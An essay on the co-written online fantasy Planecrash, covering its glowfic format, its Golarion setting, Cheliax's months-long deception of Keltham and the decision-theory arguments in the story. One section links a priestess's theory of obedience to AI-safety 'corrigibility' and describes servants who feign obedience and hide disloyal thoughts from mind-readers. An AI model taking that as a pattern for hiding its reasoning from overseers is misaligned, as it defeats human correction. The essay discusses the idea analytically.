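# lintamande and Planecrash: Decision Theory in a Co-written Fantasy

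## The story, its two authors and the deception of Keltham

Planecrash is a fantasy story of about 1.8 million words that two writers posted in turns on an internet forum between about 2021 and 2023. One is lintamande, a pseudonymous author of online fiction. The other is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posts as "Iarwain". He writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, founded the discussion site LessWrong, and had already written a very long fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Readers also call the story Project Lawful, the name of a government scheme in the plot.

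A young man named Keltham dies in a plane crash and wakes in another world, among soldiers of a country ruled by Hell. Officials there recognize the value of his knowledge and hide the nature of their country from him while he teaches them mathematics. Long stretches of the text are his lectures on probability and decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The story contains torture and sexual abuse. The warnings on its first thread, reproduced in Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, also list moral injury and nearly every other wrong people can do to one another.

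### A story in alternating posts

Planecrash is written as glowfic, which Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic guide compendium* describes as a cross between a text role-play and a co-authored story. Two writers, Alicorn and Kappa, started the form on the blogging site Dreamwidth, and it now has its own website. Each post belongs to one character and one author. The character's name, the author's username and a small portrait of the character appear beside the text. The portrait changes with the character's mood, and some posts consist of the portrait alone. A run of posts is a thread, and threads that share a plot form a continuity.

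The two writers build a scene by replying to each other. One posts what Keltham says and what he thinks of the person he is talking to. The other posts how that person reacts, or whether a door he pushes opens. They can make small corrections afterwards. TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* notes that a character in the first conversation once mentioned a billion dollars, in a world without dollars, and that the post now reads "a billion gold". Larger changes are harder because the partner's replies would no longer match the post they were answering.

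Yudkowsky wrote Keltham and invented dath ilan, Keltham's home world. lintamande wrote Carissa Sevar, the wizard who meets him on arrival, and much of Golarion, the world he arrives in. Other writers joined as the cast grew, and one of the later threads had five authors. According to Glowfic Wiki's *apprenticebard*, the writer apprenticebard wrote Korva Tallandria, who matters at the end of the deception.

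The first thread is *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. *project lawful and their oblivious boyfriend* and *my fun research project has more existential risk than I anticipated* follow it. The sixth, *what the truth can destroy*, ends with Keltham discovering the deception, and *the meeting of their minds* comes later, about four months after his arrival by the story's calendar. The pace is slow. According to a table of contents that listeners to a read-along podcast compiled and Glowfic Wiki hosts, Keltham sits down to lunch after his first morning of teaching about 91,000 words into the story.

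### lintamande's Golarion

lintamande had been writing about Golarion before Keltham landed there. The reading list in Glowfic Wiki's guide, which dates from 2019 and 2020, already has a group of Golarion threads, and lintamande is an author of every one. *ask yourself if you could have predicted this*, with apprenticebard, is the usual starting point. *baubles and bangles*, *fascinate* and *Starstone* are collaborations with Alicorn. Outside Golarion the list recommends *in color*, again with Alicorn, as the single best introduction to glowfic. It also has *Silmaril*, an enormous continuity that the two set in Tolkien's world, and *if the world can't be saved i'll save it anyway*, which lintamande wrote with Swimmer963.

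Glowfic writers reuse characters as "templates", personalities that appear in many worlds under different names and with different pasts. Several of lintamande's templates are Fëanorians, named after the family of elves in Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, and two of them appear in Planecrash. The pharaoh of Osirion, another country in Golarion, is a version of the elf Maitimo. Merenre, whose history is in *baubles and bangles*, is a version of Caranthir. Readers of the earlier threads therefore know a good deal about people Keltham has never heard of.

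Carissa is a template too, with stories that have nothing to do with Keltham. Glowfic Wiki's *Sandboxes* lists two. In *free will was a mistake*, by lintamande, Alicorn and Swimmer963, she lands in a world where people can create other people to specification. In *necessities are free*, with Alicorn, she meets a man from a planet that the wiki describes as "Space North Korea", and these loyal subjects of two terrible governments have to make sense of each other. More Carissas appear in a long continuity with Swimmer963, which Glowfic Wiki's *only that which they defend* annotates. TV Tropes observes that across these stories, Carissa is horrified when she reaches a world without an afterlife and learns that its people stop existing when they die, and that if she sees a remedy, she puts all her effort into it.

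The publisher Paizo created Golarion as the setting for the role-playing game Pathfinder. lintamande and apprenticebard reworked it heavily, and Glowfic Wiki's *Dungeons and Dragons* describes their changes. They removed or weakened spells that would have transformed the economy. They gave its countries alliances and rivalries that shift when a neighbouring country comes under new rule. Their gods have signed treaties that limit interference among mortals, and a god who performs a miracle gives up something else that the god could have done.

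They kept the game's moral categories, which place every person and god on two scales, from Good to Evil and from Lawful to Chaotic. After death, a court assigns each soul to one of nine afterlives.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | Heaven | Axis | Hell |
| **Neutral** | Nirvana | The Boneyard | Abaddon |
| **Chaotic** | Elysium | The Maelstrom | The Abyss |

lintamande explains on the same page why the Good afterlives in this version really are good: the alternative looked like an ongoing atrocity, and stories "where Good is Good" were more interesting to write. The other scale has an unusually exact meaning. A Lawful god's conduct is something that other gods can check, much as a programmer might read a program's source code and prove that it never lies for any input. A Chaotic god may be perfectly truthful but can offer no such proof. Mortals cannot show anyone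 their source code either, and most of them misunderstand the whole distinction.

Lawful Evil is therefore a coherent position, since someone can be orderly and bound by agreements while having cruel or selfish aims. Asmodeus, the god of Hell, tyranny and contracts, is its chief representative. His devils honour only the exact words of what they sign. His followers, the Asmodeans, govern the country of Cheliax for him.

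### A man from dath ilan

dath ilan is a world of about a billion people whose schools treat probability, coordination and the detection of one's own errors as basic subjects. The lower case is deliberate. In its language, Baseline, a person's name carries a marker of agency, and the inhabitants left that marker off the name of their civilisation because they had decided not to merge into a single mind. They freeze nearly all their dead in the hope of reviving them, and they have hidden their own early history from themselves. Yudkowsky had written about the place before. In *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court*, a collaboration with Alicorn that Glowfic Wiki lists, a woman named Thellim leaves dath ilan for a different fantasy world.

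Keltham considers himself a misfit there because he is more selfish than his neighbours. The government pays people to have children if it wants more people like them, and he doesn't expect to be paid. He plans to grow rich, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children to prove that his society had undervalued selfishness. Much later, the narration reveals that Civilization did want more people like him, partly because he is so easily made happy, and that he would have learned this at twenty. This is a smaller instance of the mistake that undoes him in Cheliax, where he again confidently judges a society by what it has chosen to show him.

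The plane crash destroys Keltham's body too thoroughly for it to be frozen. He wakes near the Worldwound, a region in Golarion from which demons pour into the world. The first people he meets are Chelish because, according to Glowfic Wiki, Cheliax holds the northern edge with forts that it supplies by teleportation, which only a country with Hell's money could afford. Carissa is serving there as an army wizard. When Keltham mentions that his people have no afterlife, she suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan so that he can collect their souls instead of letting them vanish. She means this kindly, although it would send a billion people to Hell. Keltham is delighted, since it sounds to him like the sort of profitable trade that two worlds should make.

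### What Cheliax hides, and how

Project Lawful is the Chelish plan to draw out everything Keltham knows and use it to conquer the world. He remembers how to make industrial chemicals such as sulphuric acid from raw materials, partly because dath ilan's novelists like to write about people in his situation, and he soon finds that a minor household spell can replace missing equipment. He wants to sell his knowledge for a fair share of the profits. He would presumably not sell it to a state that practises slavery and torture and reads its subjects' minds to police their thoughts, so the project's staff hide this from him. They also hide what Hell does to the people in it and what the word "Evil" means.

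Keltham speaks only Baseline, and magic translates everything he hears. He knows that Cheliax is "Lawful Evil", but he does not learn the actual definition of "Evil" for months. "Lawful" reassures him, because "Law" in his sense covers valid reasoning and honest dealing, and he takes devils to be serious people with high standards.

Cheliax gives Keltham a villa and a class of its best students, most of them young women. Each has to follow the lesson while playing an altered version of herself who grew up in a more pleasant country. In the narration these roles have their own names, so a student called Peranza plays "alterPeranza".

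One lesson shows how hard it is for the students to stay in character. Keltham asks the class what rule a person must follow when swapping apples, bananas and cherries. A student proposes a bad set of rates: two apples for a banana, two bananas for a cherry, two cherries for an apple. Someone who accepts all three can trade eight apples for four bananas, those for two cherries, and those for a single apple. Peranza has had plenty of practice answering under pressure, but hardly any doing so in character. She plays a cheerful, slightly flirtatious girl and argues well. Then Keltham tells her to stop guessing at the teacher's tricks and look at the mathematics. He means it as ordinary advice, but it sounds like a rebuke to her, and she briefly slips out of character.

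Keltham's lessons strain his pupils beyond the effort of acting. Much of what he teaches is how to notice when you believe something for bad reasons, and his pupils have grown up pretending, even to themselves, that they believe in Asmodeus. TV Tropes notes that a student who takes the lessons seriously may find that they never believed. Carissa's own loyalty also gives way eventually, but it takes longer.

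The deception also includes sex. Several students sleep with Keltham under orders or without being attracted to him, and the staff ask only whether they can act well enough that he won't notice.

### Why his tests fail

Keltham sometimes wonders whether he is surrounded by what he calls a Conspiracy, and he looks for evidence. TV Tropes calls his attempts half-hearted or half-baked, which is fair, but more effort of the same kind would not have helped him much.

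An illustration with invented figures makes the difficulty plain. Say that Keltham puts the chance of a conspiracy at 10%. He runs some check and it comes out clean. A clean result is 90% likely if everyone is honest, since honest people also get muddled, and 80% likely if they are lying, because they saw the check coming. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief, then gives:

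(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 0.09

His suspicion falls from 10% to about 9%. A bad result, which is 20% likely under deception and 10% likely under honesty, would have raised it only to about 18%, so he would still have thought his hosts were probably honest. If the deceivers had no warning and could pass only one such check in five, a clean result would lower his suspicion from 10% to a little over 2%, and a bad one would raise it to 47%. A test is stronger when the two likelihoods differ more, and the staff of Project Lawful spend their days reducing that difference.

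Running more checks does not fix this. If the staff could foresee and pass the first check, they can very likely pass the second, so a second clean result adds almost no evidence.

The people deceiving Keltham are well placed to anticipate him. Carissa read his thoughts by magic shortly after he arrived. Cheliax chose the house and the people in it, and when something puzzles him, he would naturally ask someone on the staff.

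The lunch after his first lesson is the best example, because there he notices something real. All morning his students' faces had moved only between "Attentiveness, Enthusiasm, and Great Enthusiasm", even when he said things that should have annoyed them. He asks whether they are using magic to control their moods. They aren't using magic; they are terrified and have long practice at hiding it. Asmodia, one of the sharper students, suggests that Cheliax trains people in dignity, as dath ilan does.

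Keltham then finds that at least three different Baseline words all translate as "dignity" in the local language, and he asks the students what they mean by it. They describe composure, reliability and carrying oneself like someone important. He means nearly the reverse. To him, a person in charge has dignity when subordinates can report that person's mistakes, or turn down a sexual invitation, without fear of later retaliation. He has found the exact point at which the two societies differ, but he concludes that there has been a misunderstanding between cultures.

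When Keltham hears that Chelish teachers rarely ask a question unless the pupil should already know the answer, he decides that the schools are badly designed and that every other institution in Golarion must be in a similar state. He ends up feeling sorry for Lrilatha, a devil who had given him some sensible warnings, and pictures her teleporting from one human blunder to the next without time to sleep.

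Each step is reasonable for a man on an alien planet, which makes the deception hard to detect. Keltham should expect a foreign country to behave strangely whether it is honest or not, so the strangeness is barely evidence either way. The students he might have suspected also supplied the innocent explanation.

A better test would have used a source that Keltham's hosts did not control, such as the prices of souls on Hell's markets. Most of the researchers had been pressured into selling their souls to devils in return for a permanent magical sense. According to Glowfic Wiki's notes on the second thread, nine of those souls were fetching high prices. Merenre, in Osirion, knew about the nine from that alone. A foreigner could tell from the prices that something remarkable was going on around these women, which Keltham could not see despite spending every day with them.

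The plot gives a plausible account of Keltham's mistake that holds up because the arithmetic behind it is sound. It doesn't measure how well a clever person would detect a real conspiracy, because Yudkowsky knew what Cheliax was hiding and chose how long Keltham would miss it.

### The discovery

Keltham learns the truth at the end of *what the truth can destroy*. Korva then gives him what TV Tropes describes as a very long and detailed speech, in which she lays out exactly how many mistakes he has made over the past several months and explains what Evil involves. She is well suited to give it, because she has spent her life keeping the sort of secret that Keltham could not imagine anyone needing to keep. apprenticebard had introduced her years earlier, in *much of the world is lawless and cruel*, as a devout Asmodean whose government executed her older sister. She was raising a niece whom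 the same government would kill if it learned that the girl was part celestial. The earlier scenes support Korva's criticism of Keltham, especially his habit of letting the people under suspicion interpret the evidence.

Once Keltham knows what Hell is, he decides that he would rather see all of Creation destroyed than let the Evil afterlives continue as they are, and he begins working out how to destroy it. Villains in dath ilan's fiction often reach a similar conclusion, that the universe contains too much suffering and ought to end. By *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham and Carissa have both used magic to raise their intelligence far beyond the human range, and they sit in a sealed room to read each other's thoughts. She first looks for a plan that would overthrow Hell without risking everything else, but does not find one.

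In the end Keltham, Carissa and Pilar Pineda, another student, become gods by touching an artefact called the Starstone, while the god Cayden Cailean gives his life to hold off the other gods. Keltham can then bargain over Hell as a god, and he would still rather end Creation than leave Hell as it is.

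## Carissa Sevar and Cheliax: order in the service of Hell

Cheliax needed a lot of teamwork to deceive Keltham for months, and got it from people who mostly feared one another. The country governs through binding contracts, rank, mind-reading magic, punishment, and a promise about what happens after death.

### How Cheliax keeps order

Many people in Cheliax expect to go to Hell whatever they do. According to TV Tropes, they commonly sell their souls to a particular devil while they can still get something in return. In *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham has worked out that souls also back Chelish money. Anyone who spends a coin is therefore trading in souls, which the court that judges the dead counts as Evil. He doesn't know how much of the country's damnation this explains, but he assumes Cheliax had a reason for setting up its currency this way.

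The chain of command runs from Asmodeus through his devils to Queen Abrogail Thrune II and the Grand High Priestess, Aspexia Rugatonn. Far below them, army wizards at the Worldwound read people's thoughts and report would-be defectors. Those who rise a little may punish their inferiors.

Friendship is a problem in such a system because friends might protect each other from their superiors. When instructors at temple schools saw that a child had grown fond of other children, they used to make the child do Evil deeds until the feeling went away. Glowfic Wiki's *Footnotes* explains that Asmodeus gave up this policy in a bargain with the goddess Milani to reduce the number of souls going to Hell, but the attitude behind it persists. Asmodia cannot work out why she is so happy to have Korva around, since her dialect has a word for "friend" but "just doesn't use it for anything".

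Death offers no escape from Hell, and for the devout it is supposed to be a promotion. After centuries of torture, Hell turns some of the dead into devils without free will. People who look forward to this are hard to threaten with execution, so Abrogail punishes them by turning them to stone and storing the statues somewhere hard to reach, so that they never arrive in Hell.

dath ilan teaches everyone the same reasoning and expects people to refuse a bad deal. The difference shows in a small exchange during the mind-reading scene. Keltham has offered to get Carissa's family to safety, and she tries to make herself feel grateful, because she wants to encourage him. He tells her that his people have a phrase for this. She can say that she has noticed the gesture and is glad they are still working together, but cannot feel gratitude right now. He needs to know that she saw him cooperate. What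 she feels about it is her own affair, whereas in Cheliax it would be a matter for inspection.

dath ilan is not entirely open with its people either. It shaped Keltham so that he would never notice he was a sadist, presumably because he would have found few willing partners there. He calls this the sneakiest thing it did to him, and says that the other aims of his upbringing are on public record. Carissa would have told him. She thinks it better to be sad than to be confused about oneself.

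### Does it work?

Abrogail has no moral objection to torture, but she thinks everyone else in her country is bad at it. In a passage TV Tropes quotes from a side thread, she says that pain easily produces terror but doesn't improve anyone's work unless an aqueduct carries water from the "FEAR LAKE" to the "RESULTS FARM". She means that victims have to see which actions will bring them less pain and be able to take them.

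Suppose the punishment for failure is F, and effort raises someone's chance of success from q to p. The effort then reduces their expected punishment by (p − q) × F. If a clerk copies a page correctly nine times in ten with care and five times in ten without, being careful reduces the expected punishment by 0.4F, so a harsher penalty gives a stronger reason to take care. But if the clerk cannot write, p and q are both zero, and effort doesn't reduce the expected punishment however large F is.

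Abrogail threatened a powerful wizard with exceptional suffering unless the Worldwound was closed within a year, in case laziness was the only obstacle, but the wizards did not know how to close it or how to find out. She also notices that mortals who hurt someone explain it by what that person has already done, while devils talk about what they want to happen next. For example, an angry master punishes a servant, sees no improvement, grows angrier and punishes again. Abrogail has written copious notes on how to punish people properly, but nobody has ever understood them.

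Readers draw different conclusions about Cheliax from this. On one view, the country is a real hierarchy of competence. Skilled, hard-working people fill the important posts, and those at the top know that they can get away with arbitrary cruelty only while the country still gains in ability overall. Some scenes support this. In one, Keltham asks his class to use the household spell Prestidigitation on a material so that it burns with a differently coloured flame. Chelish schooling has prepared the students very well for hearing "no" many times in a row, and several try desperately to be first. Keltham succeeds before them, but an aristocrat, Eulàlia Avaricia, soon follows by picturing the structure of a copper salt. Another student, Willa, gets nowhere with complicated mathematics, then licks a copper coin and produces a green flame.

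But the story shows Cheliax on its best behaviour. Nobody can force Keltham's knowledge out of him, so his hosts have to run the project in a way that suits him, and the Queen and the high priestess spend an extraordinary amount of their own time making sure of this. Once he and Carissa are both gone, the people left in charge let the project fall apart. In ordinary Chelish life, hard thinking is dangerous because it may lead to heresy and someone may be reading the thinker's mind. It is safe only for people who have no disloyal thoughts to find, or for people like Abrogail whom nobody can punish.

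An argument among the staff supports the reply. Ione Sala, a student who serves Nethys, the god of magic and knowledge, jokes with Keltham about whether they are all deceiving him. Asmodia objects that such jokes may make him suspicious. Ione answers that the Asmodeans don't understand the world they are faking, since people who don't risk torture for a wrong question would ask exactly that. Carissa sides with Asmodia and threatens to have Ione turned into a statue. Ione gives way but tells Carissa that this is a fatal mistake. Carissa's order makes Ione obey but doesn't help Carissa understand how free people talk.

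Both sides accept that Cheliax gets more done than its neighbours, but it seems much better at finding able people than at training them. Abrogail cannot teach others what she knows about punishment, and Aspexia cannot teach them what she knows about obedience.

### Aspexia and the three-year-old

Aspexia comes from the published game. Archives of Nethys' *All Creatures* describes a girl who cared for little except the myths of Asmodeus and the history of his faith, and who learned from sermons that mercy is never deserved. Planecrash gives her a theory of how to serve a god, which she once tried calling "corrigibility". The word comes from AI safety, where a corrigible agent is one that lets those it serves direct, correct or stop it. Researchers usually have in mind a machine far more intelligent than its owners, whereas in Cheliax the owner, Asmodeus, is the superior intelligence and the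 people have to make themselves easy for him to direct.

Asmodeus can tell his followers in Cheliax very little because his treaties with other gods limit what he may reveal. Hell puts his will into words by passing it down a line of devils, each less intelligent than the one before. An odd phrase in the order they receive may have a deep meaning, or it may just be a devil's poor wording.

Early in the story, such an order arrives about Carissa. She is to give up her will voluntarily, and nobody is to take the initiative in correcting her. Aspexia thinks of several explanations. Asmodeus may be contesting Carissa's soul with Irori, the god of self-improvement, under some ancient agreement. Her soul may be too valuable to exchange for the magical sense that other students received. Or Carissa may have had a new thought about serving Asmodeus that he wants her to finish. Each explanation suggests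 a different way to help, and help based on the wrong one could do harm, but following the order exactly is safe under all of them.

Aspexia has another reason to follow her instructions. If she were the sort of priestess who works around them, Asmodeus would have to allow for that when instructing her, and his agreements with other gods would be harder for him to keep.

Her subordinates cannot manage this. While Carissa is explaining herself, a nobleman named Ratarion says something that she might take as a correction, and Aspexia warns him telepathically. He sees his error, works out what Asmodeus is probably trying to achieve, and opens his mouth to encourage Carissa instead. Aspexia has to stop him again, because he is still acting on his own initiative, though he thinks he is obeying.

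Aspexia once made up a parable for her clerics about guiding a three-year-old through a dungeon full of traps with a limited number of words. The clerics had to consider how far the child should follow instructions, how far it should use its own judgement where they ran out, and how far it should guess what the instructions "really meant". When the parable failed, she made the clerics do it with real children in a real dungeon. That failed too, because people told to obey adopt obedience as a goal and then look for clever ways to achieve more of it. There is only one scene in which another Chelish character explains the idea as well as she could, and in it Aspexia shows emotion, which she rarely does.

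Her rule makes sense when a servant sees much less than the master and the order fits the case. It works less well when the order arrives garbled, because a servant who never asks what it was for is unlikely to notice. Cheliax's training also works against her. People there learn to look obedient to avoid punishment, and to bury disloyal thoughts before they fully form because their minds are read. Such people will pass for perfect servants until they get a chance to leave. Carissa later has to work out which of her beliefs were rationalizations that helped her endure Cheliax and get past its mind-readers.

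### Carissa's loyalties

At first the system suits her. She has spent eight years saving for a headband that would make her more intelligent. She hopes to avoid attention, die in due course and let Hell perfect her into a devil. When she first reads Keltham's mind, it is so orderly that she takes it for a glimpse of life with less free will, and she grows impatient to get to Hell. She was already attached to her future at four, when she got in trouble at school for misunderstanding an instruction and took comfort in the thought of grown-up Carissa and devil Carissa, who needed her to live so that they could exist.

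Keltham's arrival ends her hope of going unnoticed. She rises to direct much of the project, and TV Tropes calls her a benevolent boss by Chelish standards, though the threat to Ione shows that those standards are low. She also begins to change her religion. During a war among the gods, Keltham asks how to pray. She tells him what she learned at school, that a god is drawing a better world in sand and that each person is a grain, "light enough to find your way to where you're needed" and tenacious enough to stay there. Her answer moves him. She has added the part about a better world, since nobody had ever told her that Asmodeus wanted one, and she privately concludes she must be some kind of heretic by now.

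Carissa is so intent on improving herself that she becomes a cleric of Irori by accident. She also starts to apply something like Abrogail's test to Hell. Followers of Lawful Evil pride themselves on being practical and regard Chaotic Evil as stupidly wasteful. She comes to wonder whether Hell is any different from Zon-Kuthon, a god of misery and mutilation who torments people for his own amusement even when this hurts his other interests. Many of the damned become paving stones, which is hard to explain as training.

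When Carissa realizes that Keltham's plan might destroy the world, she could report him to Asmodeus, but she goes to Keltham instead. She suspects that she would have reported him at once if Asmodia had not told her about wanting to stop existing. Until then, Carissa had thought people wished nonexistence only on others. She also reasons that a world with Hell in it will eventually produce another Keltham, so Golarion can last forever only if Hell ends.

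By the time of *the meeting of their minds*, Carissa has discarded the gratitude that an Asmodean owes to those who made her. She would willingly serve a creator who had made her on condition that she serve, but Asmodeus, she thinks, "didn't negotiate for her loyalty, more fool he". This is a strange oversight for a god of contracts, since he might have had her agreement but treated her as property instead.

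Carissa's new intelligence raises a problem she once worked on for Aspexia. Most people's values conflict in places. Someone who becomes more intelligent notices these conflicts and resolves them, but cannot easily predict how. Carissa thinks this would make Aspexia reluctant to accept such an improvement, and Carissa's own devotion to Asmodeus has not lasted.

She is therefore wary when Keltham tries to teach her everything he knows about how minds work. dath ilan developed its mental techniques to raise dath ilani, and they resolve a person's inner conflicts in the way dath ilan prefers. She disagrees with dath ilan on almost everything that matters to her. She thinks it is wrong not to create new people if one can, all right to hurt people if one is good at it, and even all right to keep slaves one has made, or saved when nobody else would. She would ideally build every technique herself,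 as Irori's followers recommend, but there isn't time, so she goes through Keltham's techniques one by one and adopts one only if the need outweighs the risk.

Keltham points out that inventing your own methods is a very dath ilani ambition. Schools in dath ilan lead children to discover gravity for themselves. He is fairly sure that nothing in the techniques could secretly corrupt her. She agrees but remains wary, which seems reasonable, because a technique's purpose can be public and still be one she does not share.

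Irori lets Carissa go before the end. In a message quoted on TV Tropes, he expresses immense pride that she has set him free so that she can continue on her own, and apologizes for ever having thought she needed his help. The message contradicts his own domain so badly that he struggles to convey it. She then reaches the Starstone with Keltham and Pilar, after antimatter bombs have opened the fortress around it, and becomes a god.

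### Hell or nothing

In the mind-reading scene, before any of them ascends, Carissa and Keltham agree that Hell has to end and that nobody deserves to be tortured forever. Carissa would be content to build a better civilization first and let it find a way to end Hell. Keltham would rather destroy Creation, with trillions of people in it, than leave things as they are.

Carissa defends Pharasma, the goddess who made this universe and its system of judgement, as recognizably humane, and she starts with who the damned are. Ordinary armies in Golarion starve farmers and kill children. She estimates that about one person in ten across history has owned slaves, which partly explains why about one in ten goes to Hell. An afterlife full of such people would be awful even without devils.

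Keltham answers by citing the students he taught. They grew up hearing that anyone who refused to sell their soul would die at once and suffer more in Hell, and then officials took them into a banquet hall and told them to sell theirs. A priest can also damn a child with a spell called Malediction. Keltham grants that he may have met an unrepresentative sample, but he argues that a judge who permits either practice cannot care much about guilt. He also thinks that people who damn themselves have not grasped what the future will feel like, and he can now see them only as children.

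Carissa doesn't accept that confusion excuses them, and says that Keltham's students were too young to have done their worst. But she explains how the innocent get caught. If Pharasma's idea of Evil matches the human one in 99 cases out of 100, Asmodeus can look for the one where they differ and build a country around it, as he does with money backed by souls. Keltham's objection concerns the minority of the damned whom her account doesn't cover.

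For Keltham, the rest are reason enough. He does not consider an arrangement a voluntary trade if it leaves nine people better off and one worse off, and he would call it off even if only one person in a hundred were worse off. He recalls a dath ilani parable about a city of a million happy people and a thousand miserable children, in which a majority vote does not make the children's treatment right. Carissa predicts that if the people of Golarion became wiser and had time to think, they would disagree widely about whether to end the world. Those people, including everyone who is happy in Heaven, have not consented to Keltham's plan either. Giving the unwilling a veto supports his plan only if destruction harms them much less than Hell harms the damned.

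Dath ilan understands reality to be so large that every person exists in many places, and only relative amounts of existence mean anything. If Carissas made up 12 units out of 36, or an infinite third of an infinite whole, the only real quantity would be one third. Nobody can feel their own share shrink. Keltham woke up somewhere else when his plane crashed, which gives him some reason for expecting that others would too.

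Carissa had assumed that dath ilan would have a good explanation for its values, and hearing the explanation does not change her own. She cares how many worlds she lives in and for how long, whether or not she would notice the difference. If she were being murdered in her sleep in half of all worlds, she would not notice, but she would still be distressed to learn of it. To her, ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell. She also rejects any way of counting by which killing unhappy people in every world is as good as making them happy.

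Then she argues from his premises. He woke in Golarion because the crash had killed him in nearly every version of dath ilan where it happened. If something had instead destroyed 99% of dath ilans in an instant, he would have carried on in the remaining 1%. By the same reasoning, if he destroys Creation, the people in Hell will carry on, still in Hell, in the nearby copies where he failed or never came. Keltham suggests making a noise in the afterlives first, so that distant rescuers could more easily pick out the minds that heard it. She replies that in more of those worlds the noise would sound and the destruction would fail. He thinks such failures would be too rare to matter, but he relies partly on his memory of the crash, which he admits is evidence he cannot share with her.

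This is her best argument because it requires none of her unusual values. But it also uncomfortably implies that destroying the people in Heaven would matter less, since they too would carry on in the copies. She sees this, feels slightly better, and decides that the comfort is a mistake.

Carissa and Keltham also weigh good and bad differently. Keltham describes beings that gain 1 point from the best use of a piece of the world and lose 100 from the worst, and beings with those numbers reversed. Given nine excellent lives and one terrible one, the first kind would score the total as 9 − 100 = −91 and the second as 900 − 1 = 899. He believes most people are closer to the first. Carissa goes further than the second, because she thinks even the terrible life is better than no life at all. She calls his picture the bleakest possible way to imagine the universe. He replies that people who feel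 as he does don't want to destroy a world where nobody is being tortured.

Her remaining, practical objection is that Keltham keeps comparing destruction with doing nothing, when he should compare it with the next best plan against Hell, even a less promising one, that spares the other afterlives. He says that Asmodeus has made it extremely hard to destroy Hell's centre without destroying everything else. She would spend decades looking for a way. He fears that the gods would notice him in that time, that nobody would send another like him, and that all of Creation might eventually resemble Cheliax.

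Carissa is largely resigned to Keltham making the attempt. She sets out to persuade him that only ending Hell is worth risking the world, and that if Pharasma will give up Hell and nothing else, he should accept and let the world survive.

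## Law: fair shares, threats and the bargain with the gods

Keltham can bargain with gods because he and they reason by the same mathematics. He calls this mathematics Law. It covers valid inference, or which conclusions follow from which premises; probability, including Bayes' rule; utility, or choosing consistently, which the student with the fruit exchange rates failed to do; and coordination, or what several agents can get by acting together. Keltham is slow to reach coordination, and one chapter listed on Glowfic Wiki ends with him promising to say something about it "at some point or another".

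One of Keltham's exercises shows what he means by Law. He asks how many jellychips, the treats that dath ilani children divide in such puzzles, each of four students should expect if they line up in random order and whoever stands second gets eight. The students answer "two" at once, because each of them stands second a quarter of the time. Keltham had wanted them to go through all 24 possible orders, but he can't complain, since dath ilani teachers must never tell a child that a correct answer came by the wrong method. He still wants the class to separate the Law, which determines the right answer, from the shortcuts people use to compute it, because a shortcut that works for one puzzle may fail for the next.

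### Paying the driver

Much of what Keltham believes about coordination rests on functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard puzzle, shows what the theory changes. A selfish man is stranded in a desert without his wallet. A driver who can tell whether the man is lying offers to take him to his hotel for $10, payable on arrival.

Under causal decision theory, the usual academic account, one picks the act that causes the best result. Once the man is safely in his room, paying would only lose him $10, so he would not pay. He knows this in the desert and cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves without him and the man dies.

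Under functional decision theory, he should choose as if he were setting the output of his decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The driver's prediction depends on the procedure he will use in the hotel. He is therefore choosing between living with $10 less and dying with his money, so he pays, without needing a contract or other device to force himself.

The theory remains disputed. Few academic philosophers have engaged with it, and even sympathetic readers find it underspecified. Nobody seems to have derived the story's rules about threats from a formal version of the theory, so those rules depend mostly on separate arguments.

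### Ten dollars and a refusal

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* gives causal decision theory's answer, which is to accept even $1 because it is more than nothing. But a proposer who expects this will offer $1 every time.

The responder could refuse everything below $5. That removes any reason to make a low offer, but it also destroys the whole $10 whenever somebody makes one by mistake. Dath ilani children learn a gentler rule. Suppose the offer is x, so that the proposer would keep 10 − x, and suppose the responder accepts with probability p. The proposer then expects p × (10 − x). To keep this below the fair $5, the responder needs

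p < 5 / (10 − x).

An offer of $4 would leave the proposer with $6, so the responder accepts it slightly less than five times in six, and the proposer expects slightly less than $5. For worse offers, the responder lowers the acceptance rate enough that a greedier offer never earns the proposer more on average than a less greedy one. The children's version has 12 jellychips, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* converts it to dollars. In the passage it quotes, a supervising adult keeps reminding the children that the rule is only meant to stop either side from profiting from a distorted idea of fairness, not to retaliate.

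Human subjects are harsher. The acceptance rates below come from a paper that Arbital cites. The last column multiplies each rate by what the proposer would keep.

| Offer | Accepted under the story's rule (just under) | Accepted by human subjects | Proposer's average from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
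| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

Overall, a fair offer was already narrowly the most profitable one. But among subjects who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, about 92% accepted $4 and 99% accepted $5, so a proposer would average $5.52 from the unfair offer and $4.95 from the fair one. By the story's standard, these subjects accepted the unfair offer slightly too often.

The rule loses money when both players are honest but disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks $6 is a fair share for proposing, the responder refuses about one time in six. That destroys $1.67 on average and leaves the responder with an average of $3.33 instead of the $4 on offer. If the proposer sincerely offers $2, the average loss is $3.75. Real agreements also have many parts, and a deal that had to survive ten separate disagreements over a $6 and $4 split would go through only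 about 16% of the time.

One reader therefore asks whether people should revise their idea of fairness after repeated rejections. People who never revise it may go on destroying almost as much value as someone who never gives in, but if they do revise it, a stubborn opponent can move them towards an unfair split by refusing often enough. The usual answer is that children playing with other children should revise, because they are still learning how hard various tasks are for different people. Some even accept an offer and then toss back a jellychip because they think they got too much. Adults dealing with aliens should not revise, least of all towards a lopsided division. This protects them from exploitation but doesn't resolve honest disagreement about what is fair.

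Second offers also cause trouble. If the responder judges each offer separately, a proposer can offer $4, raise it to $5 only after a refusal, and keep about $5.83 on average. The responder could refuse to hear second offers, but a proposer sometimes makes one after learning something new about what the goods are worth, and then both lose a good trade.

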